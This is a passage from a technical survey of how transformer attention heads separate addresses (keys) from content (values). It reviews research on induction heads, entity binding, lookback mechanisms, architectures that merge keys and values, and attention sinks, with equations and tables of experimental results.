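*The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (Cheng, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separates the key from the value at a single position in text. After the words "Anna Oslo", a model can complete a later "Anna" with "Oslo" because an earlier layer adds information about "Anna" to the position of "Oslo". Cheng and colleagues disrupted this step in Qwen3.5-4B, which reduced the model's preference for the right answer. Restoring the original key at "Oslo" in the layer that reads it recovered 98.3% of the lost preference, while restoring the value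 instead helped far less. The disruption had mainly damaged the key, and the value at "Oslo" could still deliver the answer.

### Passing values from one layer to the next

The role of values has also inspired a change to the architecture. *Associative memory inspires improvements for in-context learning* (Burns, Fukai and Earls, 2024) starts with a one-layer memory that has no learned matrices. Its keys and queries mix each token's vector with the previous token's, and its values are the token vectors themselves. The memory can supply the missing last label in a list of objects paired with labels. However, simply removing $W_V$ from a transformer made training unstable and performance much worse.

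Burns and colleagues instead kept $W_V$ and added the first layer's values to the second layer's:

$$v^{(2)} = W_V^{(2)} x^{(2)} + v^{(1)}.$$

Write $x^{(2)} = x^{(1)} + w$, where $w$ is what the first layer added, and ignore normalisation. The new value is then

$$v^{(2)} = \left(W_V^{(2)} + W_V^{(1)}\right) x^{(1)} + W_V^{(2)} w.$$

An ordinary head has to apply the same matrix to the original vector and to the first layer's addition. A head with the extra path can treat them differently, which makes it easier to preserve the original content.

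In a two-layer transformer, passing on values reduced the training needed to reach 95% accuracy on new pairs by about 24%. Passing on queries in the same way reduced it by about 19%, and passing on keys reduced it by about 4%. Burns and colleagues trained only four networks of each kind, and the difference between values and queries on this test was not statistically significant.

The results in language models were more mixed. With 8 million parameters, the modified models predicted text only slightly better than ordinary ones. But in four sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shops, John gave the bag to", they gave the right name an average probability of about 41%, compared with 7% for the ordinary models. With a billion parameters, the average gain on four standard benchmarks was modest and came mostly from two of them, though the modified model still did clearly better on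 a harder test of names. These results are some evidence that the design improves recall from the text in small models. They do not show what values contain in ordinary transformers, which have no such path between layers.

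## How a model writes an address beside the content

A head computes the key at a token from the residual stream at that token alone. In the first layer, the stream contains little more than the word itself and perhaps its position. Yet the best address for a word is often something else in the text, such as the title before a name or the box that holds an object. An earlier head has to copy this information to the word's position before a later head can match it. The stream there then holds both the word and its address, and the later head's key matrix must extract the address while its value matrix extracts the word.

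### Induction in two steps

Kamath and colleagues traced this process in Claude 3.5 Haiku with the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". At the first "Sally", a group of heads reads from the "Aunt" before it and writes a feature that means "the last token was Aunt". According to QK attribution, the heads read there because a "first name" feature in the query at "Sally" interacts with a feature in the key at "Aunt" that means "title before a name" and is also active on words like "Mr.".

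At the second "Aunt", heads in later layers give higher attention scores to names, and higher still to the names of aunts and uncles. They therefore read from "Sally" and raise the probability of that word.

The algebra shows how the two steps connect. Let $x_A$ and $x_S$ be the vectors at the first "Aunt" and "Sally", and let the early head attend from "Sally" to "Aunt" with weight $\alpha$. After it has written its output, the vector at "Sally" is

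$$x_S' = x_S + \alpha\, W_O^{(1)} W_V^{(1)} x_A.$$

If $x_{A'}$ is the vector at the second "Aunt", the later head's unscaled score for "Sally" is

$$x_{A'}^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_S \;+\; \alpha\, x_{A'}^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, W_O^{(1)} W_V^{(1)} x_A.$$

The second term compares one "Aunt" with the other, although the head is reading from "Sally". Researchers call this K-composition because a later head builds its key from an earlier head's output.

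The steering experiment on the keys at "Sally", described earlier, confirms that the later heads need an address there to find the name. The role of position is less clear. In a text with several titled names, each name should attend to its own title, but Kamath and colleagues leave open how the heads do this.

Other work gives evidence that the later heads depend on the earlier ones. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) trained small transformers on an artificial matching task. The loss dropped just as heads that attend to the previous token appeared in the first layer and induction heads appeared in the second. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) removed eight previous-token heads from Pythia 1B, and the model's accuracy on repeated random text fell from 4.05% to zero. Removing random heads did not lower it. The same test was less informative in two other models. OLMo 1B had an accuracy of only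 1% before any heads were removed, and in OLMoE, removing random heads caused most of the same drop.

### Why one layer is not enough

With only a single layer, a head at the second "Aunt" in the same text can easily match the first "Aunt", but the value there is "Aunt". The required value is at the next position, where the key contains nothing about "Aunt".

*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer must be exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer to perform the same induction task. A simplified case shows why. Suppose a text alternates between marks and candidate answers, and one special mark indicates that the next candidate is correct. In a single layer, each candidate has the same key and value whether or not the special mark precedes it. The candidates therefore contribute the same amount to the head's sum wherever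 the mark stands, and that contribution would have to contain every candidate in readable form for the model to recover the correct one. A two-layer transformer avoids this because its first layer can attach the mark to the right candidate.

The need for two layers comes from a convention of the architecture, which always pairs the key at a token with the value at the same token. Xu, Wang and Chen (2025), in *KV shifting attention enhances language modeling*, relax this convention. In their design, each head mixes the key and the value at position $i$ with those at the previous position:

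$$\hat{k}_i = a_1 k_i + a_2 k_{i-1}, \qquad \hat{v}_i = b_1 v_i + b_2 v_{i-1}.$$

The four coefficients are learned separately for each head. With $a_1 = 0$, $a_2 = 1$, $b_1 = 1$ and $b_2 = 0$, the position of "Sally" has the key of "Aunt" and the value of "Sally", so one head can do the whole task. The shift only goes backwards, so it is compatible with the causal mask.

Shifting also reduces the width a model needs. In the standard two-layer construction that Xu and colleagues analyse, the residual stream is twice as wide as a token's vector, because each position must hold both its own token and the previous one. Their one-layer construction with shifting needs only the width of a single token's vector. In a test on random sequences with a vocabulary of 8,000 tokens, a standard one-layer model struggled to learn induction. A standard two-layer model and a one-layer model with shifting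 both learned it perfectly, but the one-layer model learned much faster. With the residual stream reduced to eight dimensions, the two-layer model learned very poorly.

The change also seems to help language models of ordinary size. A model with 2.9 billion parameters, trained with the change on 340 billion tokens, scored 55.4% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The standard version scored 52.9%. The training data was private, and Xu and colleagues ran almost all their experiments only once. They found no improvement on small tasks that depend more on memorised word sequences than on the context, which fits the idea that the change helps by making induction easier.

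Masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden words and can attend in both directions, have to copy addresses to both sides of the match because a hidden word gives them no token from which to build a query. *Induction in Both Directions* (2026) finds that an early head copies a neighbouring word to both the hidden position and the position of the answer, and a later head matches the two copies. Some heads use the previous word and others use the next one.

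### Binding by shared tags

Induction works when the address is next to the content and the question repeats it. But a model often has to connect words that are further apart, such as a person and a country, and keep each pair separate from the others in the text. Psychologists call this the binding problem.

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, proposed an influential early account. Their texts state, for example, that Alice lives in the capital city of France and Bob in that of Thailand, and then ask for one person's city. In this account, the model gives both members of a pair the same abstract tag, a binding ID. To answer the question about Bob, it looks for the country whose tag matches his. The tag is a vector that the model adds to the word's own representation:

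$$z_{\text{person}} = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad z_{\text{country}} = f_A(a) + b_A(k).$$

Here $e$ is the person, $a$ is the country, and $k$ is the number of the pair. The vectors $b_E(k)$ and $b_A(k)$ can differ, as long as the model treats them as belonging together.

To test this, Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the tags of the first and second pairs by averaging over many texts. They then added or subtracted this difference to exchange the tags of the two countries, the two people or both, while leaving the words in place. They scored LLaMA-30B's answers by the original text:

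| Tags exchanged | Accuracy for the first person | Accuracy for the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| People | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |

Either exchange alone reversed the answers, and both together restored them, as exchanging keys and values did in the two-item memory. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. The tags are also fairly general. In texts with three pairs, tags estimated from a task about fruits gave an accuracy of 0.80, compared with 0.88 for tags from the original task and 0.30 without tags.

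Feng and Steinhardt also altered the rotary encoding so that the two people appeared to have swapped places, and the answers hardly changed. This is compatible with later findings, covered below, that the tags record the order of mention, because a model can write "second pair" into the residual stream as it reads and then match that tag even if the word's apparent position changes.

Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which models bind words without using binding IDs. Their interventions, like the "mosaic" swaps, also changed keys and values together, so the results show that binding IDs connect the pairs, but not that attention uses the IDs as keys.

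In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) asked where such tags come from. They trained small networks on sequences like "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", to which the answer is "tall", using arbitrary tokens instead of words. Exchanging the tags changed the answer in only 23% of cases when the vocabulary had five tokens, but in nearly all cases with larger vocabularies. A network without attention also reached 100%.

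In a related task, continuing patterns such as ABA or ABB, a transformer that used one matrix for queries, keys and values formed abstract role tags as reliably as an ordinary transformer. Varied training data therefore seems to matter more for forming these tags than separate keys and values do. However, a network without attention has no keys, so its tags cannot work as addresses in the sense used here.

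### Following a reference

Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, describe more precisely how a model uses such tags. They call the process a lookback. It begins with a source reference, which is information that identifies something in the text, such as "the second character". Attention copies the reference to two places:

- The address is the copy beside the information that the model may need later. That information is the payload.
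- The pointer is the copy at the later position where the model needs the payload.

A head at the later position computes its query from the pointer and its keys from the addresses. The copies in the pointer and the matching address need not be identical, as long as the query and key matrices give them a high dot product. The head attends to the matching address and moves the payload to the later position through its OV circuit. An ordinary induction head needs a copy only on the key side, because the query comes from the repeated word itself.

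This arrangement suits a model that reads from left to right, because it processes a story before it has access to the question that follows. The model can store addresses beside whatever might be useful and create a pointer once the question appears, rather than preparing every possible answer in advance.

The main experiment used short stories about drinks. In one, Bob fills a container with beer, and then Carla fills another with coffee. Neither sees what the other does. When asked what Carla believes her container holds, the model should answer "coffee". In a second story, Carla acts first and uses tea, so the correct answer is "tea". Prakash and colleagues took the residual stream vector at the final colon of the second prompt, just before the answer, and inserted it at the same place in the first. They repeated this for 80 pairs of stories and for every layer of Llama-3-70B-Instruct.

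| Layers where they inserted the vector | Answer | What the vector contains |
|---|---|---|
| 34 to 52 | Beer | A pointer to the first drink |
| After 56 | Tea | The payload from the second story |

"Beer" is not the correct answer to either prompt. If the inserted vector contained the name of the drink, the model should answer "tea", and if the vector had no effect, the model should still answer "coffee". A pointer to "Carla's drink" would also lead to "coffee" in the first story. The result makes sense if the vector contains a reference to the first drink, which the model then looks up in the story it is reading. The change between layers 52 and 56 marks where this lookup happens.

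Each story in this test has only two drinks, so an intervention that merely suppressed "coffee" could also leave "beer" as the obvious alternative. Tests with longer lists, described below, make this explanation unlikely.

Prakash and colleagues also looked for the addresses. They reversed the order of a story's two sentences, keeping the same characters, objects and drinks, and copied the vector at each drink from the reversed story to the same drink in the original. This changed the references stored at those positions but not the words. When they did this between layers 33 and 38, the model answered with the other drink. Exchanging the source references at the characters and objects in layers 20 to 34 caused the same switch, but only if they held the vectors at the drinks fixed. Otherwise the pointer and the address changed together and still matched.

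The need for a match also appeared in prompts where one character could see the other. According to Prakash and colleagues, the model creates a reference for the sentence that says so and uses it to add the observed character's knowledge to the observer's. They tried to transfer the visibility information from a prompt in which the characters could see each other to one in which they could not. Between layers 24 and 31, the transfer worked only when they changed both the sentence and the later question and answer, as one would expect if an address and a pointer have to agree.

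### A payload that becomes a pointer

Answering the question about Carla takes two lookbacks. The model numbers the characters, objects and drinks by order of mention. It first uses the character's and object's numbers to find the drink's number, then uses that number to find the word for the drink.

| Step | Pointer at the end of the prompt | Address at the drink | Payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding lookback | Numbers of Carla and her container | The same two numbers | Number of the drink: second |
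| Answer lookback | Number of the drink: second | The same number | The word "coffee" |

The number of the drink is the content that the first step retrieves, and in the second step it determines where to look. The query for the second step includes what the first step wrote to the residual stream:

$$q^{(2)} = W_Q^{(2)} \Big( x + W_O^{(1)} \sum_j \alpha^{(1)}_j v^{(1)}_j \Big).$$

"Address" and "content" are therefore roles that the same information can play in different steps. "Second drink" is the content of the first lookup and the address in the next. Someone who examined the values of the first lookup would find a reference to the answer rather than the word "coffee", and might wrongly conclude that these heads did not help produce it.

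Gandikota and colleagues found a similar chain in Qwen3-VL-8B, where binding heads pass on the location of a panel and gaze heads then read the letter there. The binding heads write the pointer at the word for the shape, and it reaches the end of the prompt by two routes. The model kept its answer in 99.7% of cases when the researchers stopped the final colon from attending to that word, and in 90.6% when they instead stopped the tokens in between from attending to it. Blocking both routes reduced the figure to 25.3%, so a model can store copies of a pointer at several tokens.

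### Three ways to find a bound word

Numbering items by order of mention works well for two drinks but less well for twenty. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, examined longer lists and found that models combine three kinds of pointer. Suppose a list states that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In another list, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves. The researchers inserted the vector from the end of the second prompt into the first. Each kind of pointer predicts a different answer:

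| Mechanism | What the inserted pointer refers to | Answer in the first list |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | Jam |
| Lexical | The pair that contains Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | The word "pie" itself | Pie |
| No effect | | Tea |

The two main tasks used lists of 20 groups of up to three words each. When the inserted position was at the beginning or end of the list, the positional mechanism almost completely determined the answer. The answer moved to a particular place among 20, so elimination can't explain the switch the way it could have in the earlier stories, which had only two drinks.

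In the middle of the list, the exact position explained only about 20% of the answers. Many of the other answers were words from neighbouring groups, so the model still represented the position approximately. The positional pointer spreads its influence over several groups there, while the lexical and reflexive pointers each favour a single group.

The model needs a reflexive pointer for some questions because of the causal mask. In "Ann loves pie", information about Ann can move forward to "pie" and serve as its address, so the lexical mechanism can answer "What does Ann love?". But information about "pie" cannot move backwards to "Ann", so no key at "Ann" can contain it, and a lexical lookup for "Who loves pie?" would fail. The model first has to retrieve a pointer to Ann from "pie", then use it to find the word "Ann". The pointer is reflexive because it comes from "Ann" and leads back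 to "Ann".

The mask also allows a more direct solution, in which an earlier layer could copy Ann's name to "pie" and a head could return it in one step, as in the two-item memory. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this in Gemma-2-2B, a small model from Google. They changed the second prompt so that its answer was a word absent from the first, such as "cod". If the inserted vector had contained the answer itself, the model should have given that word. It did not when the researchers inserted the vector just before the retrieval layer, but it did when they inserted it one layer later. The vector had therefore first contained a pointer with no target in the new text, and only afterwards the word. The later result also shows that the model was not generally unable to give an answer absent from the text.

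In groups of three words, the mechanisms the model used depended on the target's place in the group, as one would expect from the mask. When the question asked for the first word, the model used the reflexive mechanism to support the positional one. For the last word it mainly used the lexical mechanism, and for the middle word it used both the reflexive and lexical mechanisms.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three mechanisms in a simple formula for the score of group $i$:

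$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\, \mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\, \mathbf{1}\{i = i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\, \mathbf{1}\{i = i_R\}.$$

The positional, lexical and reflexive pointers refer to groups $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, respectively. The positional term is a bell curve whose width $\sigma$ depends on the place in the list. The other two terms each add a fixed amount to one group.

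The researchers report 95% agreement between this formula and the language model. This is an average similarity of 0.95 between predicted and actual probabilities, where 1 means identical, not a share of correct predictions. A formula with a single exact position scored 0.44, below the 0.50 for treating all groups as equally likely. When the target came first in its group, removing the reflexive term lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.69, but removing the lexical term made almost no difference. These numbers come from Gemma-2-2B on one task, although the researchers found similar trends on other tasks and in a Qwen model. They studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters on two tasks, and ran all ten tasks on only two of the models.

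Lengthening the text with filler sentences between the groups weakened the lexical mechanism in Gemma-2-2B and made the positional one less precise. With 10,000 tokens of filler, positional information almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. This might explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

The vectors in these experiments come from the end of the prompt, so they contain the pointers. Lee and colleagues found subspaces for order and word identity inside queries and keys, which suggests that the addresses have corresponding parts.

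An address can also have two coordinates. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) studies texts that state several facts about each person, such as where Sean and Jose were born and where they live now. At each place name, Llama3-8B and Qwen3-8B represent the person's number and the relation's number along separate directions, which together form a grid. The paper also tests an indirect question: if Sean goes with Perm, where he lives, what goes with Jose? To find the right cell, the model has to take the relation from "Perm" and the person from "Jose". Changing the relation's number at "Perm" lowered the score of the original answer and raised that of the place in the next column. Disturbing the grid reduced accuracy much more than disturbing random directions did.

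### Exchanging objects between boxes

A stored address can become outdated when the text describes a change. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking in large language models*, studied prompts in which Box R contains a rabbit, Box S a sock and Box T a toy. The text then instructs the model to swap the items of Boxes S and R, and asks what Box R contains. The model could update its record of the boxes as soon as it reads about the swap, or it could leave the record unchanged and apply the swap when it answers. In the second case, it would convert the tag of Box R into that of Box S and use the converted tag to look up the object.

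The evidence favours the second possibility. Interchange interventions in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 showed that "sock" reaches the answer directly from its original sentence, while information about the boxes passes through the sentence about the swap. Oh and Demberg also inserted vectors from a prompt with a different arrangement. Inserting them at the full stop after the swap affected answers only for the box in question. Inserting them at the final colon had a stronger effect, which appeared for questions about all three boxes. If the model had stored a complete new arrangement at the full stop, inserting a vector there should have changed the answers for every box.

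The researchers then identified 38 of the model's 672 attention heads that together answered 89% of the questions correctly, compared with 34% for random sets of the same size. At the end of the prompt, some of these heads use the converted tag to select where to read. The researchers estimated the directions that represent the tags in these heads' queries and keys and shifted them separately. If the heads match tags, shifting only the query or only the keys should redirect attention, and shifting both should leave it unchanged.

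| Part shifted | Change in attention, Gemma 2 9B | Change in attention, Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | −0.28 | 0.17 |
| Query | 2.66 | 0.18 |
| Keys of boxes and objects | 2.08 | 1.20 |
| Query and keys | −0.12 | 0.98 |

The numbers are changes in the log ratio between attention to the new target and attention to the original one. Gemma 2 9B followed the predicted pattern closely. This experiment gives more direct evidence than the binding ID experiments because it changes the heads' keys without changing their values. In Llama, shifting the keys worked but shifting the query did little, so the two shifts did not cancel. Llama's queries may represent the tag in a way that an average difference cannot capture, or the matching may work differently.

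In Gemma 2 9B, shifting only the boxes' keys redirected attention by 1.92 but barely affected the answer, while shifting only the objects' keys changed both. A head can therefore find a matching tag at a box without getting the answer there, because the object's name is stored elsewhere. The study covers only short texts with one relevant swap, although information seemed to flow similarly with more boxes and an extra, irrelevant swap.

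*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found the same delay with other changes. The prompts described objects being put into seven boxes, removed, or moved between boxes. At the end of a prompt, a probe could tell with nearly 90% accuracy whether CodeLlama-13B represented an object as being in the box asked about. Probes for the locations of all objects stayed below 30%. A linear probe can miss information stored in another form, but the result suggests that the model collects the information it needs about the box in question instead of keeping a record of all seven.

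When the text puts a new object into a box, the model uses a chain of heads similar to the one it uses for the initial description. When the text removes an object, the model instead marks the object with a "removed" tag, which makes it less likely to name that object later. Tang and colleagues could detect information about removal at both the object and the box. Erasing it at the object made the model name the object again, while erasing it at the box had no effect.

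The tag thus marks the object without specifying a box. Tang and colleagues predicted that the model would make mistakes whenever the box matters. They placed a hat in Box 3, told the model to remove the hat from Box 0, and asked what Box 3 contained. CodeLlama-13B wrongly omitted the object in 84% of such cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. Erasing the tag restored the missing object in about 66% and 59% of these failures, respectively.

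## Where addressing and content do not separate

In the chains of lookups just described, a reference to a drink was content in one step and an address in the next, but within each step the keys still determined where the head read and the values supplied the content. Other findings count more directly against a clean division. Of the four claims set out at the start, they don't affect the definition of attention as a weighted sum of values, because it only restates the formula. They can weaken the other three: the causal claim (keys determine where a head reads and values what it gets), the representational claim (keys hold only addresses and values only content) and the location claim (a model's knowledge is stored in its values).

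### Two projections of one vector

The key and the value at a token both come from the same residual stream vector $x$. Suppose $x = c\,u + r$, where the number $c$ is some piece of content, $u$ is the direction that represents it, and $r$ is everything else. The key is then

$$k = c\, W_K u + W_K r.$$

A linear probe can recover $c$ exactly if some direction $p$ in key space satisfies $p \cdot W_K u = 1$ and $p \cdot W_K r = 0$ for every $r$ that occurs. This fails if $W_K$ maps $u$ to zero, or if the rest of the key varies in so many directions that no such $p$ exists. But training puts little pressure on $W_K$ to discard $u$. Content in a key does harm only if it disturbs the attention scores, and it can't disturb them if the queries are perpendicular to $W_K u$. A probe can still find the content in that case, even though it has no effect on where the head attends. We should therefore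 expect keys to carry some content by default, and the representational claim would need evidence that training removes it.

*Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that values cluster by word as strongly as keys do. In all 32 layers, a fit based on the word's identity predicted the value better than one based on neighbouring tokens. This is only weak evidence against the representational claim, since a word's identity is also a useful address. Keys and values did differ clearly when the same study replaced real vectors with synthesized approximations. Approximate keys raised the prediction loss of Llama-3.1-8B by 0.386, while approximate values raised it by only 0.017. Yet with real keys and approximate values, Mistral-7B found the right stretch of distant text but failed to read the required content in all 16 test documents. This supports the causal claim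 that keys and values serve different functions, even though they can contain similar information.

### Models that share keys and values

If separate keys and values were essential, a model trained with $W_K = W_V$ should perform badly. Kayyam, Madan Gopal and Lewis (2026), in *Do Transformers Need Three Projections?*, trained such models on about 10 billion tokens and compared them with models that share projections in other ways. One of these is grouped-query attention, in which several heads have their own queries but share keys and values. In multi-query attention, all the heads in a layer share them.

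| What the model shares | Cache saved, 300M parameters | Rise in perplexity, 300M | Rise in perplexity, 1.2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keys and values are the same | 50% | 3.1% | 2.5% |
| Groups of heads share keys and values | 75% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| All heads share keys and values | 94% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| Queries and keys are the same | 0% | 4.9% | not trained |
| All three are the same | 50% | 25.4% | not trained |

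Using one vector as both key and value raises perplexity only slightly, so a model can work without the division. However, the table also has evidence that the division is useful. Sharing one set of keys and values across all 16 heads of a layer saves far more memory than merging keys with values, and raises perplexity about half as much.

Kayyam and colleagues also report a smaller gap on standard tests, where the 1.2-billion-parameter models averaged 35.99% with merged keys and values and 36.40% without. This comparison is weak evidence, because both models were close to guessing on most of the tests. In ordinary trained models, they found a cosine similarity of 0.73 between the key and value matrices, against 0.42 between the query and key matrices, which they take as a sign of redundancy. But a change of basis can change these similarities without affecting the model's behaviour, so the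 training results are better evidence.

A merged vector can also keep its address and content apart internally. Suppose the first half of the vector at "pie" represents pie and the second half represents Ann. If the query is zero in the second half and the output matrix ignores the first, the head works exactly like the two-item memory. A model that doesn't store address and content separately may therefore still separate them within the vector, with fewer dimensions for each.

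Grouped-query attention raises a different difficulty. For head $h$, the score and the output depend on

$$x_i^\top W_Q^{(h)\top} W_K\, x_j \qquad \text{and} \qquad W_O^{(h)} W_V\, x_j.$$

Heads in a group share $W_K$ and $W_V$, but each head still has its own QK and OV circuits. A single key must therefore serve as the address for several different lookups, and a single value must contain whatever any of the heads passes on. What a key encodes has to be determined separately for each head that reads it.

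The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced latent attention in 2024 with its DeepSeek-V2 model. The model caches one short vector $c_j = W_D x_j$ per token and expands it into a key $U_K c_j$ and a value $U_V c_j$ when needed. As Kayyam and colleagues note, the keys and values remain functionally independent after this expansion. The brackets in the formulas can also go elsewhere. Leaving rotary encoding aside,

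$$q \cdot U_K c_j = (U_K^\top q) \cdot c_j, \qquad \sum_j \alpha_j U_V c_j = U_V \sum_j \alpha_j c_j.$$

On the right-hand sides, $c_j$ is both the key and the value. The same regrouping works in an ordinary head, with $x_j$ in place of $c_j$. The division between address and content therefore lies in the two maps a head applies, and does not require separate key and value vectors. Anyone making a claim about what keys and values represent has to specify which of these equivalent descriptions they mean.

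Two recent families of models merge the roles outright. In *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model combines the entries of several tokens into one compressed entry, which all heads use as both key and value. This brings position into the content. The entry for position $j$ has undergone a rotation $R_j$ in its last 64 dimensions, so a weighted sum of entries would carry the absolute positions of its sources. The model corrects this by rotating the output at position $i$ backwards:

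$$R_{-i} \sum_j \alpha_{ij} R_j c_j = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} R_{j-i}\, c_j.$$

The output then depends on the distance to each source, so in this design distance affects what a head receives as well as where it reads. Because DeepSeek-V4 merges keys and values, *Physically Partitioned KVCache Format for CPU--GPU Load Balancing in MoE Inference* (2026) had to leave a competing system out of its comparison on that model. The omitted system divides work between processors at the boundary between keys and values.

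DeepSeek-V4 nevertheless reintroduces keys that serve only as addresses. In about half of its layers, a component called the lightning indexer compares its own queries and keys to select the entries that the main attention may read. These indexer keys deliver no content. The designers separated selection from retrieval to reduce the compute needed to search a million tokens.

All but the two smallest of Google's Gemma 4 models reuse keys as values in the layers that attend to the whole text. According to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), this reduces the cache of those layers by 37.5%. The saving is less than half because these layers apply rotary encoding to a quarter of each key, and the rotated numbers differ from those in the value. The 31-billion-parameter model rotates 128 of the 512 numbers in each key, so it must store 512 + 128 = 640 numbers per key-value pair instead of 1,024.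 The implementation in *Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once* (2026) uses the figure of 640.

*Memory Attention* (2026) found that keys work better as values before the rotation that encodes position than after it, so it seems that a key reused as a value should not carry position. Among its small test models, the best average accuracy came from values made by adding a memory term to the key, so values may benefit from some content of their own even when they reuse the key.

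All these designs count against the representational claim as a general truth about transformers. They do not count against the causal claim, because a merged vector still affects the output in two ways, through the attention score and through the weighted sum.

### Strong matches that return almost nothing

Attention weights sum to 1, so a head must still read something even when no token is relevant. Wang (2026) traces the research on this problem in *Abstention and Noise Filtering*. In 2023, Evan Miller proposed adding 1 to the denominator of the softmax so that a head could return nothing. Xiao and colleagues described how models instead direct unwanted attention to the first token, which is called an attention sink. Research from 2024 found that sinks come with extreme activations in the residual stream and unusually short value vectors.

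Value length matters because a token contributes $\alpha_{ij} v_j$ to the head's sum, and the length of this vector is the attention weight times the length of the value. Here is an invented example with three tokens:

| Token | Attention weight | Length of value | Length of contribution | Share of the three lengths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 29% |
| "Ann" | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.15 | 54% |
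| "loves" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 18% |

A plot of the attention weights would suggest that the head reads the first token, but "Ann" contributes almost twice as much. (A model can rescale its values and undo the change in $W_O$, so it is safer to measure the length of $W_O v_j$.)

The length of a value acts as a second weight. Wang proves this for any non-negative factors $g_j$ that multiply the values:

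$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, g_j v_j = Z_i \sum_j \tilde{\alpha}_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad \tilde{\alpha}_{ij} = \frac{\alpha_{ij}\, g_j}{Z_i}, \qquad Z_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, g_j.$$

Scaling the values is equivalent to changing the attention weights and then multiplying the whole output by $Z_i$. If we use the lengths in the table as the factors, the new weights are the shares in its last column and $Z_i$ is 0.28. Values can therefore help select which tokens contribute to the output, but only crudely, because a short value reduces a token's contribution for every query, whereas a key can match one query and not another.

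Wang trained language models of several sizes to see how this works in practice. In the 124-million-parameter model, the first position received 6.0% of all attention, and its value vector was on average 0.42 times as long as those of later tokens. In the 350-million-parameter model, the figures were 11% and 0.36. The ratios are less extreme than in the example, but they are averages over all heads, including those without a sink.

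Short values also attract attention elsewhere in the text. The quarter of positions with the shortest values received 36% of the attention in the smaller model and 46% in the larger one. Wang then added pieces of unrelated values, each 0.8 times as long as the head's median value, to these short values. The smaller model's prediction loss rose by 2.63, a severe deterioration. The model thus relies on these heavily attended values staying short.

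When a model has another way to read nothing, the short values at the first token disappear. Wang gave each head a learned number $b$, called a sink logit, which enters the softmax as if it were the score of an extra token with a value of zero:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{l} e^{s_{il}}}.$$

In the 124-million-parameter model, the first position's share of attention fell from 6.0% to 0.5%, and its value returned to ordinary length. Corrupting short values in the same way now raised the loss by only 0.13. OpenAI's gpt-oss models and DeepSeek-V4 have sink logits, so a head's total attention to real tokens can fall close to zero.

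### How sinks arise and how gates remove them

The query biases described earlier explain the sinks in GPT-2, but many models without such biases also have sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, described another way sinks form in the Llama and Qwen models. The first token can attend only to itself, so early attention layers apply the same fixed linear map to it in every text. This map moves the token's vector towards a direction that an early feed-forward layer amplifies enormously in a few coordinates. In the seven models they tested, more than 98% of vocabulary items triggered this process when placed first.

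Each later layer normalises the first token's vector before computing its key. A few huge coordinates dominate the normalised vector, so it is nearly the same whatever the first word was. The resulting keys occupy only one or two dimensions and carry almost no information about the token. In some heads, ordinary queries lie closer to this nearly constant key than to the keys of other tokens, and those heads have an attention sink.

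To find out what sinks are for, Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained variants of a 7-billion-parameter model. Changing the normalisation removed most of the extreme activations but left the sinks, so these activations are one way to produce sinks but are not required. Other variants used gates, which are learned multipliers that can shrink a head's output. When the model computed one gate per head from the current token's representation, the sink ratio, which measures how common sinks are, fell from 46.0% to 6.4%. With a separate gate for each coordinate, it fell to 4.5%. Fixed gates, which do not depend on the text, left it above 41%. Perplexity was about the same in all these models.

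A head therefore seems to use a sink to shrink its output. When the head has nothing useful to retrieve for the current position, that position's query matches the sink's key. Training on short texts encourages this behavior. When the researchers computed the training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096, the sink ratio dropped to 13.0% and perplexity did not get worse.

The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes value-state gated attention, which multiplies each value by a function of that value alone before the weighted sum. Wang found that models with this kind of gate still sent 7.1% of their attention to the first position. The value there kept its ordinary length, and the gate suppressed it. According to a theorem in *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), a gate on the head's output weakens the training signal that reaches a sink's value even if the attention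 weights stay the same.

Sinks require amending the causal claim, because the match between queries and keys can regulate how much a head writes as well as choose between sources. Sinks also make it unsafe to treat the most attended token as the source of the content. Some sinks do carry information, however. Wang cites research from 2026 that distinguishes sinks that let a head do nothing from sinks that broadcast information to later tokens.

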